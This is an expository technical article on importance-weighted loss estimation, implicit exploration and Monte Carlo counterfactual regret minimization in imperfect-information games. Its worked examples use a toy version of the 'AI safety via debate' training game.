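# Importance-weighted loss estimation and implicit exploration when games are learned from sampled play

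## Sequential games, regret and learning from played games

Importance-weighted loss estimation is a statistical method for learning to play a game from games already played. A player who finishes a game learns how it went, but not how it would have gone with other moves. The method compensates by dividing each observed result by the probability of producing it, so rarely tried lines of play count for more when they occur. The estimates are correct on average, but a single one can be far off, especially in long games. Implicit exploration reduces this problem by adding a small constant to the probability before the division, which keeps the estimates from growing huge but makes them slightly too low on average.

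Importance-weighted loss estimation and implicit exploration come from the study of bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's payoff. Researchers later applied both ideas to games with many moves and hidden information, such as poker. The ideas are also relevant to a proposed way of training AI systems, in which two systems debate a question in front of a judge and learn from who won.

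### The game tree and what each player sees

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules of such a debate. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side gains what the other loses.

A smaller version serves as an example. Two debaters take turns making three statements each, choosing each statement from four candidates. Both see all earlier statements. Before the first statement, chance draws the judge's leaning, which makes some kinds of argument more persuasive to the judge than others. Neither debater learns this leaning. After the sixth statement, the judge gives a verdict of 1 if the first debater wins and 0 if the second does. This verdict is the only reward.

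A game tree shows every way a game can go. It branches wherever chance or a player makes a choice, and each endpoint has a result. To represent hidden information, the tree groups positions into information sets. Each set consists of all positions that a player cannot tell apart when it has to move, so the player must choose with the same probabilities at every one of them. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of poker, where the first player to act does not know the other hands, so all deals that give this player the same cards belong to one information set. In the debate, an information set corresponds to the transcript so far and contains one position for each leaning the judge might have.

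Neither debater knows anything the other doesn't, which makes the example simpler than poker. Anyone who knew the judge's average verdict on every possible transcript could solve the game by working backwards from the last statement, but the debaters don't know those averages. Irving and colleagues also point out that a game without hidden information can behave like one with it when the debaters have limited capacity, so the general definitions are worth keeping.

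Perfect recall is the assumption that a player never forgets its own past moves and observations. It implies that exactly one sequence of the player's own information sets and moves leads to each information set, so the player's information sets form a tree. *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* (2026) uses only the learner's tree, which consists of the learner's information sets, the learner's actions and the ends of the game.

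A policy gives the probability of each move at each of a player's information sets. The learner's policy is usually written $\mu$ and the opponent's $\nu$. The learner plays $T$ games, makes $H$ moves in each, chooses from $A$ actions at each move, and has $X$ information sets in total. The opponent has $Y$ information sets and chooses from $B$ actions at each move. For either debater, $H = 3$ and $A = 4$.

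### The learner's share of the probability

The probability that a game takes a particular course is a product with one factor for every choice along the way. Write $\theta$ for the judge's leaning, $a_1, a_2, a_3$ for the first debater's statements and $b_1, b_2, b_3$ for the second's, and let $x_h$ and $y_h$ be their information sets at their $h$-th turns. A complete debate then has probability

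$$p(\theta)\;\cdot\;\mu(a_1|x_1)\,\mu(a_2|x_2)\,\mu(a_3|x_3)\;\cdot\;\nu(b_1|y_1)\,\nu(b_2|y_2)\,\nu(b_3|y_3).$$

The first factor belongs to chance, the middle group to the first debater and the last group to the second. The middle group is the learner's own reach probability, the product of its own move probabilities along the path. For the path up to and including the learner's $h$-th move, it is written $\mu_{1:h}(x_h,a_h)$. A debater who picks uniformly at every turn has an own reach probability of $1/4 \times 1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/64$ for each third statement. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2023) states the same split for games in general. The split requires perfect recall, because otherwise two positions in one information set could follow different moves by the learner, and the information set would have no single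 own reach probability.

The split pays off when the opponent's policy stays fixed. The first debater's chance of losing is the sum of the product above over all debates that end in a verdict of 0, and in every term of that sum the learner's policy appears only as an own reach probability. Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games...*, therefore gather everything else into a loss for each information set and move. For the third statement of a debate that loss is

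$$\ell_3(x_3,a_3)=\nu(b_1|y_1)\,\nu(b_2|y_2)\cdot\Pr(\text{verdict }0\mid x_3,a_3),$$

where the last term averages over the judge's leaning and the opponent's final reply. Suppose the second debater would make its two statements in the transcript with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and the judge would find against the learner one time in ten after a strong third statement. The loss for that statement is then $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. The learner's expected loss over the whole game is

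$$\langle\mu,\ell\rangle=\sum_{x,a}\ell_h(x,a)\,\mu_{1:h}(x,a),$$

where the sum runs over every information set $x$ of the learner and every move $a$ there, and $h$ is the turn to which $x$ belongs.

In games with rewards at several steps, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss at each step is one minus the reward. The debaters' first two turns bring no reward, so under this convention each would have a loss of 1. This loss is the same for every policy, so the example can leave it out.

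The expected loss is thus a sum of the entries $\ell$, which the opponent and chance fix, weighted by the learner's own reach probabilities $\mu_{1:h}$. The learner chooses these weights, but the weights of the moves at an information set must add up to the weight of the earlier move leading there. The expected loss is linear in the weights but not in the separate move probabilities, because each weight is a product of them.

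### Regret, exploitability and why averages matter

An opponent who is also learning changes its policy from game to game, and the loss vector changes with it, becoming $\ell^t$ in game $t$. Regret measures how much more the best fixed policy in hindsight would have earned than the policies the learner used. With $V^{\mu,\nu}$ for the learner's expected reward and $\mu'$ for any fixed policy,

$$R^T=\max_{\mu'}\sum_{t\le T}V^{\mu',\nu^t}-\sum_{t\le T}V^{\mu^t,\nu^t}=\sum_{t\le T}\langle\mu^t,\ell^t\rangle-\min_{\mu'}\sum_{t\le T}\langle\mu',\ell^t\rangle.$$

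If a debater's policies have an expected total of 480 wins over 1,000 debates, and the best single policy would have had an expected total of 530 against the same sequence of opposing policies, the debater's regret is 50 wins, or 0.05 per debate. This comparison keeps the opponent's policies fixed, so it ignores how the opponent might have reacted to that single policy.

Exploitability concerns the worst opponents a player could meet, whether or not it has met them. For a pair of policies $(\mu,\nu)$ it is

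$$\max_{\mu'}V^{\mu',\nu}-\min_{\nu'}V^{\mu,\nu'},$$

the total that opponents playing best responses could gain against the two. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

A theorem that Kozuno and colleagues call folklore ties the two quantities together. Let both players play $T$ games and take the average of each one's policies, $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\nu$. Values are linear in each player's reach probabilities, so a best response to $\bar\nu$ earns per game exactly what the best fixed policy would have earned on average against $\nu^1,\dots,\nu^T$. That exceeds what the first player did earn by its average regret. The same goes for the second player with the signs turned round. What the first player did earn appears in both calculations and cancels, leaving

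$$\text{exploitability of }(\bar\mu,\bar\nu)=\frac{R^T_{\max}+R^T_{\min}}{T},$$

where $R^T_{\max}$ and $R^T_{\min}$ are the regrets of the first and second player. With average regrets of 0.05 and 0.03, the averaged debaters have an exploitability of 0.08. If both players' regrets grow more slowly than the number of games, the averages approach equilibrium, and neither player has to know anything about how the other learns.

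The average policy must weight the behaviour in each game by the learner's own reach probability. If the learner reaches an information set with own reach probability 0.9 in the first game and always plays $a$ there, then reaches it with probability 0.1 in the second game and always plays $b$, the average policy plays $a$ there with probability $0.9/(0.9+0.1)=0.9$. Averaging the two behaviours directly would give 0.5, and the theorem would no longer hold.

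Training each player to beat the other's current policy does not work in general. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, gives a game with two moves per side where the first player wins 1 if both choose A, wins 4 if both choose B, and loses 2 otherwise. In equilibrium, each side plays A two thirds of the time. Players who take turns best-responding to each other switch between A and B forever. Even their average policies settle at playing each move half the time, and this pair of policies has an exploitability of 1.5.

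The theorem covers only the average policy, and the current policies may keep cycling. For this reason, *The Harder Path* (2026) treats the average as a proxy. It belongs to a growing literature on methods whose current policies themselves converge.

### Counterfactual regret minimization with the whole tree in view

The remaining task is to find policies with low regret. A policy for a long game has many parts, one for each information set, and Zinkevich and colleagues showed that a learner can improve each part separately. Their algorithm is called counterfactual regret minimization (CFR).

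It rests on the counterfactual value of an information set, which is its value to the player weighted by the probability that everyone else's moves would bring the game there. An information set that the opponent rarely lets the game reach therefore gets little weight, since a mistake there has little effect on the player's expected result. The player's own probability of getting there is left out because the player might be wrong to avoid that part of the game. Bai and colleagues write the counterfactual loss of a move as its own entry in $\ell$ plus all the entries further down the tree, each weighted by the probability that the learner's later moves lead to it.

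At the first debater's third turn in the earlier example, the opponent's part of the transcript has probability $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. If the four candidates would win with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their counterfactual values are 0.18, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.02, and the turn is worth 0.10 under a uniform policy. Each candidate's regret is its value minus the turn's value, which gives 0.08, 0, 0 and −0.08. CFR adds these regrets to a running total for each candidate. Regret matching then plays each candidate in proportion to the positive part of its total, or uniformly if no total is positive. In the next iteration, it therefore plays the first candidate every time.

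Suppose the second debater has meanwhile updated too, and has found a reply that cuts the first candidate's chance of winning to 0.3, with everything else unchanged. The turn is now worth 0.06 under the current policy, and the new regrets are 0, 0.04, 0.04 and −0.04. The totals become 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 and −0.12, so the next policy plays the candidates with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0.

A full iteration does this at every information set of both players. Regret matching first fixes the two current policies. The program then walks down the tree, multiplying the probabilities, and reads the result at the end of each path. On the way back up, as Schmid describes it, each position takes the average of the values below it, and each information set sums the values of its positions, weighted by what chance and the opponent contributed to the probability of reaching them. The program then adds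 the resulting regrets to the totals, and adds the current policies, weighted by each player's own reach probability, to the running averages.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall average regret is at most the sum of the positive average regrets at its information sets. With regret matching, that sum is at most $X\sqrt{A}/\sqrt{T}$ times the range of the rewards, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. Perfect recall is again essential. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) explains that without it the sum need not bound the overall regret, although games in which players forget are attractive because they have fewer information sets to store.

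Each of these updates needs the results of moves that nobody made. The value of the second candidate depends on how the opponent would have answered it and what the judge would then have decided. The same is true of every candidate at every turn, including turns the current policies never reach. The program must therefore know the opponent's policy, the probabilities of chance events and the result at every end of the tree. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, timed these updates on four games with 22 to 98 million histories. One iteration of CFR took from 28 seconds to two minutes, while an update from a single played game took at most 150 microseconds.

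In practice, even the inventors of CFR avoided walking the full game tree. Their simplified version of Texas Hold'em poker had about 1.65 trillion game states, but they drew the cards at random in each iteration and so visited only 18,496 of them. Two billion iterations took less than 14 days on four processors. They sampled only the cards, so for each deal the program still followed every possible sequence of bets, with access to both players' policies.

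### What a single played game reveals

A debater in training has much less information. Under trajectory feedback, also called bandit feedback, the learner sees only its own observations, moves and rewards in the games it plays. In Kozuno and colleagues' setting, players do not know the probabilities of chance events, or even which positions exist, and they learn a reward only by making the moves that produce it. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, add that the learner may be unable to start a game from a chosen position, in which case it cannot go back to try the other moves. Judging debates also takes human time, which Irving and colleagues expected to be too scarce to cover even the debates that take place. Full CFR would need a verdict on every possible debate.

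After one debate, the first debater has the three transcripts at which it moved, its own three statements and one verdict. The transcripts include the opponent's statements, but not the probabilities with which the opponent chose them, and the debater never learns the judge's leaning. The verdict gives direct information about one entry of the loss vector $\ell^t$, the one for the third statement the debater made. The debater has no observations for the other three candidates at that turn, or for anything that would have followed the statements it passed over earlier. It doesn't observe even the one entry directly. In the example above, that entry was 0.02, a probability that takes the opponent's choices into account, whereas the observed loss is either 0 or 1.

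The same gap exists in games with a single move. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) presents a method that makes a learner's current policies converge when each player sees the utility of every action. The method breaks down when each player receives only one number for the action played, so the paper adds a component that estimates the whole vector of utilities.

In longer games, the expected loss has a linear form that suggests the same remedy. Regret depends on the games played only through the vectors $\ell^t$, and counterfactual losses are weighted sums of their entries. A learner with a good enough substitute for $\ell^t$ could therefore run CFR, or another low-regret method, without knowing the opponent's policy or the judge's leaning. The remaining problem is to estimate $\ell^t$ from one trajectory at a time. The standard estimator divides the observed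 loss by the learner's own reach probability.

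## Estimating values from one played game

### The estimate for a single move

The division is simplest in a bandit problem, where the learner makes only one move per game. In the adversarial version, each of the $A$ options has a loss between 0 and 1 that may change arbitrarily from round to round. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks one option at random, with probabilities it sets itself, and sees only that option's loss.

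Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, solved this problem with an algorithm named EXP3. It produces an estimate for every option in every round, including the options the learner did not pick. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, writes the estimate in terms of losses. If the learner picks option $a$ in round $t$ with probability $p_t(a)$, then

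$$\hat\ell_t(a)=\begin{cases}\ell_t(a)/p_t(a)&\text{if the learner picked }a,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the learner picks an option with probability 0.1 and the option's loss this round is 0.5, the estimate is 5 when the option is picked and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5. For an option with probability $p$ and loss $\ell$, the average is $p\cdot(\ell/p)+(1-p)\cdot 0=\ell$. The probabilities depend on earlier rounds, but the learner fixes them before it picks, so the calculation holds in every round.

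EXP3 passes these estimates to Hedge, an algorithm for learners who see every option's loss. Hedge keeps a running total of each option's losses and picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta\cdot\text{total}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta=0.1$, an estimated loss of 5 multiplies the option's weight by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, and leaves the other weights unchanged.

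Hedge's expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln A}$ when it sees all the losses. When it uses estimates instead, the bound becomes $\sqrt{2AT\ln A}$, which is only twice as large with four options. The estimate for a rarely picked option can be enormous, and its average square can be as large as $1/p_t(a)$. But the proof weights each option's average square by $p_t(a)$, so each option contributes at most $p_t(a)\cdot 1/p_t(a)=1$, and all of them together at most $A$. Most of the increase in the bound is unavoidable, because no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{AT}$.

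### From one move to a game tree

Lanctot and colleagues developed Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization (MCCFR), a family of algorithms that extends the estimate to games with many moves. These algorithms run CFR with counterfactual values estimated from a sampled part of the game tree. Outcome sampling, the member of the family that samples least, uses one complete played game per iteration and updates only the information sets visited in that game.

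Write $z$ for a complete game and $u(z)$ for the learner's result in it. Let $\rho(z)$ be the product of the probabilities of everything that chance and the opponent did in $z$, and let $\mu_{x:z}$ be the product of the learner's own move probabilities from information set $x$ to the end of the game. The counterfactual value of $x$ is then

$$v(x)=\sum_{z\text{ through }x}\rho(z)\,\mu_{x:z}\,u(z).$$

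The learner's own probabilities before $x$ are missing from this sum, as the definition of counterfactual value requires. If the algorithm samples game $z$ with probability $q(z)$, the outcome-sampling estimate is

$$\tilde v(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\rho(z)\,\mu_{x:z}\,u(z)}{q(z)}&\text{if }z\text{ passes through }x,\\[2ex]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proof that this is right on average takes one line. Each game occurs with probability $q(z)$, so the average estimate is

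$$\sum_{z\text{ through }x}q(z)\cdot\frac{\rho(z)\,\mu_{x:z}\,u(z)}{q(z)}=v(x).$$

The cancellation works only if $q(z)$ is positive for every game that contributes to the sum. The value of a single move at $x$ has the same form, except that the sum covers only games in which the learner makes that move, and the product $\mu_{x:z}$ starts after that move. A regret is the difference between two such values, so the estimated regrets are also right on average.

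The proof also holds when the sample is a group of games rather than a single game. Lanctot and colleagues let the algorithm draw any group of games, and divide each game's result by the probability that the drawn group contains that game. If the only group is the set of all games, the algorithm is ordinary CFR. If each group contains all the games with the same cards, it is the card-sampling version that Zinkevich and colleagues used for poker.

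### One iteration of outcome sampling

Each iteration begins with a game played under the sampling policy $\xi$, which may differ from the current policy $\mu$. The algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the sampled choices to get $q(z)$. It then moves forward along the path and computes the probability that each player's current policy would have reached each position. Finally, it works back from the final result, multiplying in the probabilities of the remaining moves and updating the learner's information sets as it reaches them.

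The update itself is short. Let $g$ be the estimated value of the move $a$ that the learner made at $x$. Every other move at $x$ has an estimated value of zero, so the estimated value of the information set is $\mu(a|x)\,g$. Subtracting it gives the regrets:

$$\tilde r(x,a)=\bigl(1-\mu(a|x)\bigr)\,g,\qquad \tilde r(x,b)=-\mu(a|x)\,g\quad\text{for every other move }b.$$

The algorithm adds these estimates to the running totals, and regret matching turns the totals into the next policy. Lanctot (2013) points out in *Monte Carlo Sampling and Regret Minimization for Equilibrium Computation and Decision-Making* that the time per iteration grows with the length of the game and doesn't depend on how many moves are available at each turn.

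The average policy also needs correcting, because each iteration skips most information sets and their averages miss an update. Lanctot compared three remedies. The first divides each update by the probability of sampling the position, which makes the averages right in expectation by the same argument as before. The second multiplies the update by the number of iterations since the last visit, as if the policy had not changed since then. The third keeps an exact record of the missing updates, which can take 50% more memory. In tests on two small games, the first remedy worked best, even though its updates are the noisiest.

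### Why the learner need not know the opponent's policy

The estimate contains $\rho(z)$, which a debater doesn't know. But suppose the opponent plays its current policy while the games are sampled, and chance events occur with their real probabilities. Then $q(z)$ is $\rho(z)$ times the learner's own sampling probabilities, $\xi_{1:H}(z)$, and the unknown factor cancels:

$$\tilde v(x)=\frac{\mu_{x:z}\,u(z)}{\xi_{1:H}(z)}.$$

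The learner can compute the remaining terms from its own policies and the result. The opponent's probabilities still affect the estimates because they affect how often each game occurs. A reply that the opponent makes twice as often appears in twice as many games, so it gets the right weight without an explicit factor. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the estimate to train neural networks on games for which the learner has no simulator.

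If the learner also samples from its current policy, so that $\xi=\mu$, its later move probabilities also cancel. The estimated value of its $h$-th move is then $u(z)/\mu_{1:h}(x_h,a_h)$, the result divided by the learner's own reach probability.

The same division estimates the loss vector $\ell$ directly. For the information sets and moves that the game visited, the estimate is

$$\hat\ell_h(x_h,a_h)=\frac{1-r_h}{\mu_{1:h}(x_h,a_h)},$$

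where $r_h$ is the reward at the learner's $h$-th move, and all other entries are zero. A game visits a given move with a probability equal to the learner's own reach probability times everyone else's contribution. Dividing by the former leaves the latter times the expected loss, which is exactly the entry of $\ell$. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) makes the same step from one move to many, replacing the probability of the move with the learner's own reach probability.

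In the example debate, one entry for the third statement was 0.02. A debater who picks uniformly has a 1/64 chance of making the three statements that lead to this entry, so a defeat after making them produces an estimate of 64. This happens with probability $0.02/64$, or once in 3,200 debates on average. The estimate for that entry is zero in all other debates, so its average is again 0.02.

### One update in the example debate

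Suppose the first debater's policy picks uniformly at the first turn and gives probability 0.5 to the statements it makes at the second and third turns. At the third turn, its policy over the four candidates is 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, as it was after two iterations of CFR in the earlier calculation. When sampling, the debater picks a statement uniformly at random with probability 0.4 and otherwise follows its policy. A statement with policy probability 0.5 then has sampling probability $0.4\times 0.25+0.6\times 0.5=0.4$. A statement with policy probability 0.25 also has sampling probability 0.25.

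The probability of sampling the debater's three statements is therefore $0.25\times 0.4\times 0.4=0.04$. The debater wins, so the result is 1, and the estimated value of the last statement is $1/0.04=25$. For the second statement, the algorithm multiplies this by 0.5, the probability that the policy would have made the third, which gives 12.5. Multiplying by 0.5 again gives 6.25 for the first.

| Turn | Probability under the policy | Probability under sampling | Estimated value of the statement | Estimated value of the turn | Regret for the statement made | Regret for each other statement |
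|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 1.56 | 4.69 | −1.56 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | −6.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | −12.5 |

These estimates are far from the true values. The third statement has a true counterfactual value of $0.2\times 0.3=0.06$ against the second debater's updated policy from the earlier calculation. An estimate of 25 occurs only when the debate follows this path and ends in a win, which has probability $0.04\times 0.06=0.0024$. The average is correct, since $25\times 0.0024=0.06$, but the estimate is zero in about 416 of every 417 debates.

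A defeat would have made every estimate in the table zero and changed no regrets. The learner could instead count losses, as Seldin does, and then only a defeat would change the regrets. Both versions give the same regrets on average, because every debate ends in either a win or a loss. Unmade moves get an estimate of zero in both, which makes them look as bad as a certain defeat when the learner counts wins, but as good as a certain win when it counts losses.

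### Why every move needs some probability

At the third turn, the running totals before this debate were 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 and −0.12. The update raises the first to 12.58 and pushes the others below −12, so regret matching now plays the first candidate every time. If the debater sampled only from its current policy from here on, it would make the same statement whenever the debate returned to this turn. That statement's regret would be zero because the policy makes no other statement. A win would lower the other three totals further, and a defeat would leave them unchanged. The debater would never try the other statements again, even if one of them would win every debate.

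The proof of unbiasedness doesn't cover this case. Games with the other three statements are sampled with probability zero, so there is nothing to cancel, and their results are missing from the average. A policy can also be right to give a move zero probability, but the learner can't check this without sampling the move.

The usual remedy is to mix in random moves. With a share $\varepsilon$ of random choices, the sampling policy is

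$$\xi(a|x)=\frac{\varepsilon}{A}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu(a|x),$$

so no move has a sampling probability below $\varepsilon/A$. In the example, $\varepsilon=0.4$ guarantees each statement a probability of 0.1, and each sequence of three statements a probability of at least 0.001. The smallest such probability matters, because the regret bound for outcome sampling is inversely proportional to it. Xu and colleagues use the same mixture, and apply it only to the player whose regrets they are updating, so that the opponent's probabilities still cancel.

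The original EXP3 mixes in random moves as well. Auer and colleagues explain that because it counts rewards, without this mixing the learner could stop picking an option with low early rewards before its large rewards arrived. The mixing also limits the size of the estimates, which their proof requires. Seldin's version counts losses and has no mixing. Exponential weights never reach zero, and an option's total loss stays the same when the learner doesn't pick it, so the option becomes more attractive as the other options' losses build up. Regret matching lacks this protection because it can give a move zero probability.

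Random moves make the learner play worse in the sampled games than its current policy would. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, 78% of debates contain at least one randomly chosen statement. The estimates still describe the current policy, since the division corrects for the difference, so in training the only drawback is the effort spent on poor moves. When the sampled games count, the random moves also worsen the learner's actual results. Lanctot and colleagues suggest choosing the amount of exploration to balance this effect against the effect of small sampling probabilities, which requires knowing in advance how many games the learner will play.

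Lanctot tested how much randomness works best by trying shares from 0.2 to 1 in small versions of Bluff, a bidding game with dice, and Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards. Shares between 0.5 and 0.8 did well, and 0.6 was a good choice overall. Above 0.6, learning became slow or erratic when each sampled game was used to update both players, but not when the players were updated in turn. The regret bound alone would favour making the smallest sampling probability as large as possible. A more moderate share worked better, which suggests that sampling likely games more often helps.

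### Trying all of one player's moves

External sampling, the other new scheme in the 2009 paper, samples only the choices of chance and the opponent. At the learner's own turns, the algorithm tries every move. The probability of including a game is then $\rho(z)$, which cancels completely and leaves

$$\tilde v(x)=\sum_{\text{sampled }z\text{ through }x}\mu_{x:z}\,u(z).$$

The learner does not divide its estimates by a sampling probability, and in the debate they always lie between 0 and 1. To update the first debater, the algorithm draws the judge's leaning once. It then tries all four statements at each of the first debater's turns and draws one reply from the second debater after each statement. This covers 21 of the first debater's information sets and produces 64 complete debates, each with its own verdict. The full tree has $4^6=4{,}096$ transcripts for each possible leaning, so the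 64 debates in an iteration are only the square root of that number.

Lanctot and colleagues proved that external sampling needs at most a constant factor more iterations than CFR to reach the same regret bound, for a given probability that the bound holds. When both players make similar numbers of decisions, each iteration takes only about the square root of the computation of a full pass, so external sampling needs much less computation overall in large games. New methods still build on it. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026), for example, keeps its regret estimates and changes only how the algorithm draws chance events.

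However, the method cannot work under trajectory feedback because it has to return to earlier turns with the judge's leaning unchanged. Xu and colleagues note that this requires a perfect simulator of the game. Outcome sampling needs only the debates that the learner plays.

### The experiments of 2009

Lanctot and colleagues compared the two sampling schemes with full CFR on four games of similar size but different structure. In their version of Goofspiel, each player uses seven cards to bid secretly for point cards and learns only who won each bid. One-Card Poker uses a deck of 500 cards. In Latent Tic-Tac-Toe, a move stays hidden until the opponent has made the next one, and is lost if its square is already taken. Princess and Monster is a chase on a three-by-three grid in which neither player knows where the other is.

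| Game | Histories (millions) | Information sets (thousands) | Time per iteration, full CFR | Outcome sampling | External sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Card Poker | 22.4 | 2 | 28 s | 46 µs | 99 µs |
| Goofspiel | 98.3 | 3,294 | 110 s | 150 µs | 150 ms |
| Latent Tic-Tac-Toe | 70.4 | 16,039 | 38 s | 62 µs | 70 ms |
| Princess and Monster | 91.8 | 20 | 120 s | 85 µs | 28 ms |

In Goofspiel, outcome sampling can thus process more than 700,000 games in the time of one full CFR iteration. But each game gives much less information than a full pass, so the methods should be compared by how low they bring exploitability with the same amount of computation. Lanctot and colleagues measured computation by the number of positions visited, and found nearly identical results when they used running time instead. They also ran CFR with a shortcut that skips parts of the tree the opponent's current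 policy never reaches. For outcome sampling, they set the share of random moves to 0.6.

The largest gain came in Goofspiel. Both sampling schemes brought exploitability below 0.5 after visiting a few million positions, while CFR needed 2.5 billion. A game of this Goofspiel lasts at most 14 moves, so for outcome sampling a few million positions amount to a few hundred thousand games. External sampling beat CFR in all four games, though only narrowly in Latent Tic-Tac-Toe. Outcome sampling was the best method in Goofspiel but did worse than CFR in Latent Tic-Tac-Toe, where the shortcut cut a CFR iteration from 142 million positions at the start to as few as 5 million later on.

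Lanctot later repeated the comparison with a different way of averaging the policies and added a larger version of Bluff. External sampling again beat CFR by a wide margin in every game. Outcome sampling did poorly in Bluff, which Lanctot attributes to the game's many bad moves with large subtrees behind them. CFR soon stops visiting these subtrees, but outcome sampling keeps exploring them. Outcome sampling's success in Goofspiel may come from the point cards running from highest to lowest. This order makes the first few bids matter most, and outcome sampling updates early decisions more often than the other methods do for the same computation.

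These results mainly concern the early part of learning. Sampling speeds up early progress but doesn't improve the long-run rate, since the regret bounds of all three methods shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Schmid writes that sampling methods usually converge more slowly than full passes over the tree, even after accounting for the fact that each of their iterations takes less computation, and attributes this to the variance of their estimates. By the time Schmid wrote, full passes had also improved through CFR+, a variant that resets negative regret totals to zero. CFR+ often converges much faster than CFR in practice, but it loses this advantage with sampled values.

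## Why the variance grows with the depth of the game

Most of the variance comes from dividing by the learner's reach probability. Each move multiplies that probability by another number below one, so in longer games the nonzero estimates become rarer and larger.

### How fast it grows

Consider a learner who picks uniformly among $A$ moves at each of $H$ turns. It makes any particular sequence of $H$ moves with probability $A^{-H}$. In those rare games the estimate is the observed loss times $A^H$, and in all others it is zero. If the sequence always loses, and no opponent or chance event interferes, the average estimate is $A^{-H}\cdot A^H=1$, which is correct. The average of its square, or second moment, is

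$$A^{-H}\cdot(A^H)^2=A^H.$$

Squaring the estimate includes the large factor twice, and the small probability cancels only one of the two. The second moment is therefore $A^H$, and subtracting the square of the average gives a variance of $A^H-1$. Each extra turn multiplies the second moment by $A$. The second moment is 64 for the example debate and one million for a game with six moves among ten options each.

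An opponent and a judge make the true entry $\ell$ smaller than 1. With results of 0 or 1, the estimate equals $1/\mu_{1:H}$ with probability $\mu_{1:H}\,\ell$, so its second moment is $\ell/\mu_{1:H}$. For the third statement, whose entry was 0.02, this gives $0.02\times 64=1.28$. The standard deviation is about 1.13, or 57 times the entry. If both sides kept their policies fixed, the debater would need about 320,000 debates to estimate this entry with a standard error of 10% of its value. With six moves, each chosen from ten options, and the same entry, the debater would need five billion debates.

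### Reach, mismatch and outside randomness

The outcome-sampling estimate, $\mu_{x:z}\,u(z)/\xi_{1:H}(z)$, divides by the probability of all the learner's sampled moves. For an information set $x$ at the learner's $h$-th turn, this probability splits into a part before $x$ and a part from $x$ onwards:

$$\tilde v(x)=\frac{1}{\xi_{1:h-1}}\;\cdot\;\frac{\mu_{x:z}}{\xi_{x:z}}\;\cdot\;u(z).$$

The reach factor $1/\xi_{1:h-1}$ is large when the learner rarely reaches $x$. The mismatch factor $\mu_{x:z}/\xi_{x:z}$ differs from 1 when the policy under evaluation is not the sampling policy. The result $u(z)$ depends on the opponent, chance and the judge, which also affect whether the game passes through $x$.

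The earlier update of the first debater shows how the first two factors change along a single path.

| Turn | Reach factor | Mismatch factor | Estimated value of the turn after a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.56 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.25 | 12.5 |

Late turns suffer most from the reach factor. Early turns have more moves still to come, so they are more exposed to mismatch.

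The second moment of the mismatch factor follows from a short calculation. At a single turn, the ratio $\mu(a)/\xi(a)$ averages $\sum_a \xi(a)\cdot\mu(a)/\xi(a)=1$, provided the sampling policy gives some probability to every move that $\mu$ might make. The average of its square is

$$c=\sum_a\xi(a)\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\xi(a)}\right)^2=\sum_a\frac{\mu(a)^2}{\xi(a)}.$$

If every turn has the same $c$, the second moment over $H$ turns is $c^H$. When the two policies agree, $c=\sum_a\mu(a)=1$, and the mismatch factor is 1 in every game. Any disagreement makes $c$ larger than 1, so the second moment grows exponentially with $H$. The table below gives the result for four candidate statements per turn.

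| Policy under evaluation | Sampling policy | $c$ | After 3 turns | After 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | The same policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 40% random moves | 1.125 | 1.4 | 10.5 |
| Always the same statement | 40% random moves | 1.43 | 2.9 | 1,250 |
| Always the same statement | Uniform | 4 | 64 | 1.1 trillion |

A learner can limit mismatch by exploring less in longer games. If it plays a share $\varepsilon$ of its moves at random, $\xi(a)$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)\mu(a)$, so $c$ is at most $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. Setting $\varepsilon=1/H$ keeps the second moment over the whole game below 4 for games longer than two turns. The learner would then evaluate its own policy well but learn almost nothing about sequences it rarely plays, because the policy guarantees each sequence a probability of only $(1/HA)^H$. For 20 turns and four statements, this is about $10^{-38}$,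 compared with about $10^{-12}$ under uniform play.

The estimate varies even without reweighting, because the opponent and the judge don't behave the same way every time. If a debater always makes the same three statements and samples from that policy, its weights are all 1, but its estimate of the entry 0.02 still has a variance of $0.02\times 0.98=0.0196$. Under uniform play the variance is 1.28, about 65 times as large. No choice of weights for the debater's own moves can remove the 0.0196, and only averaging over more debates can reduce it.

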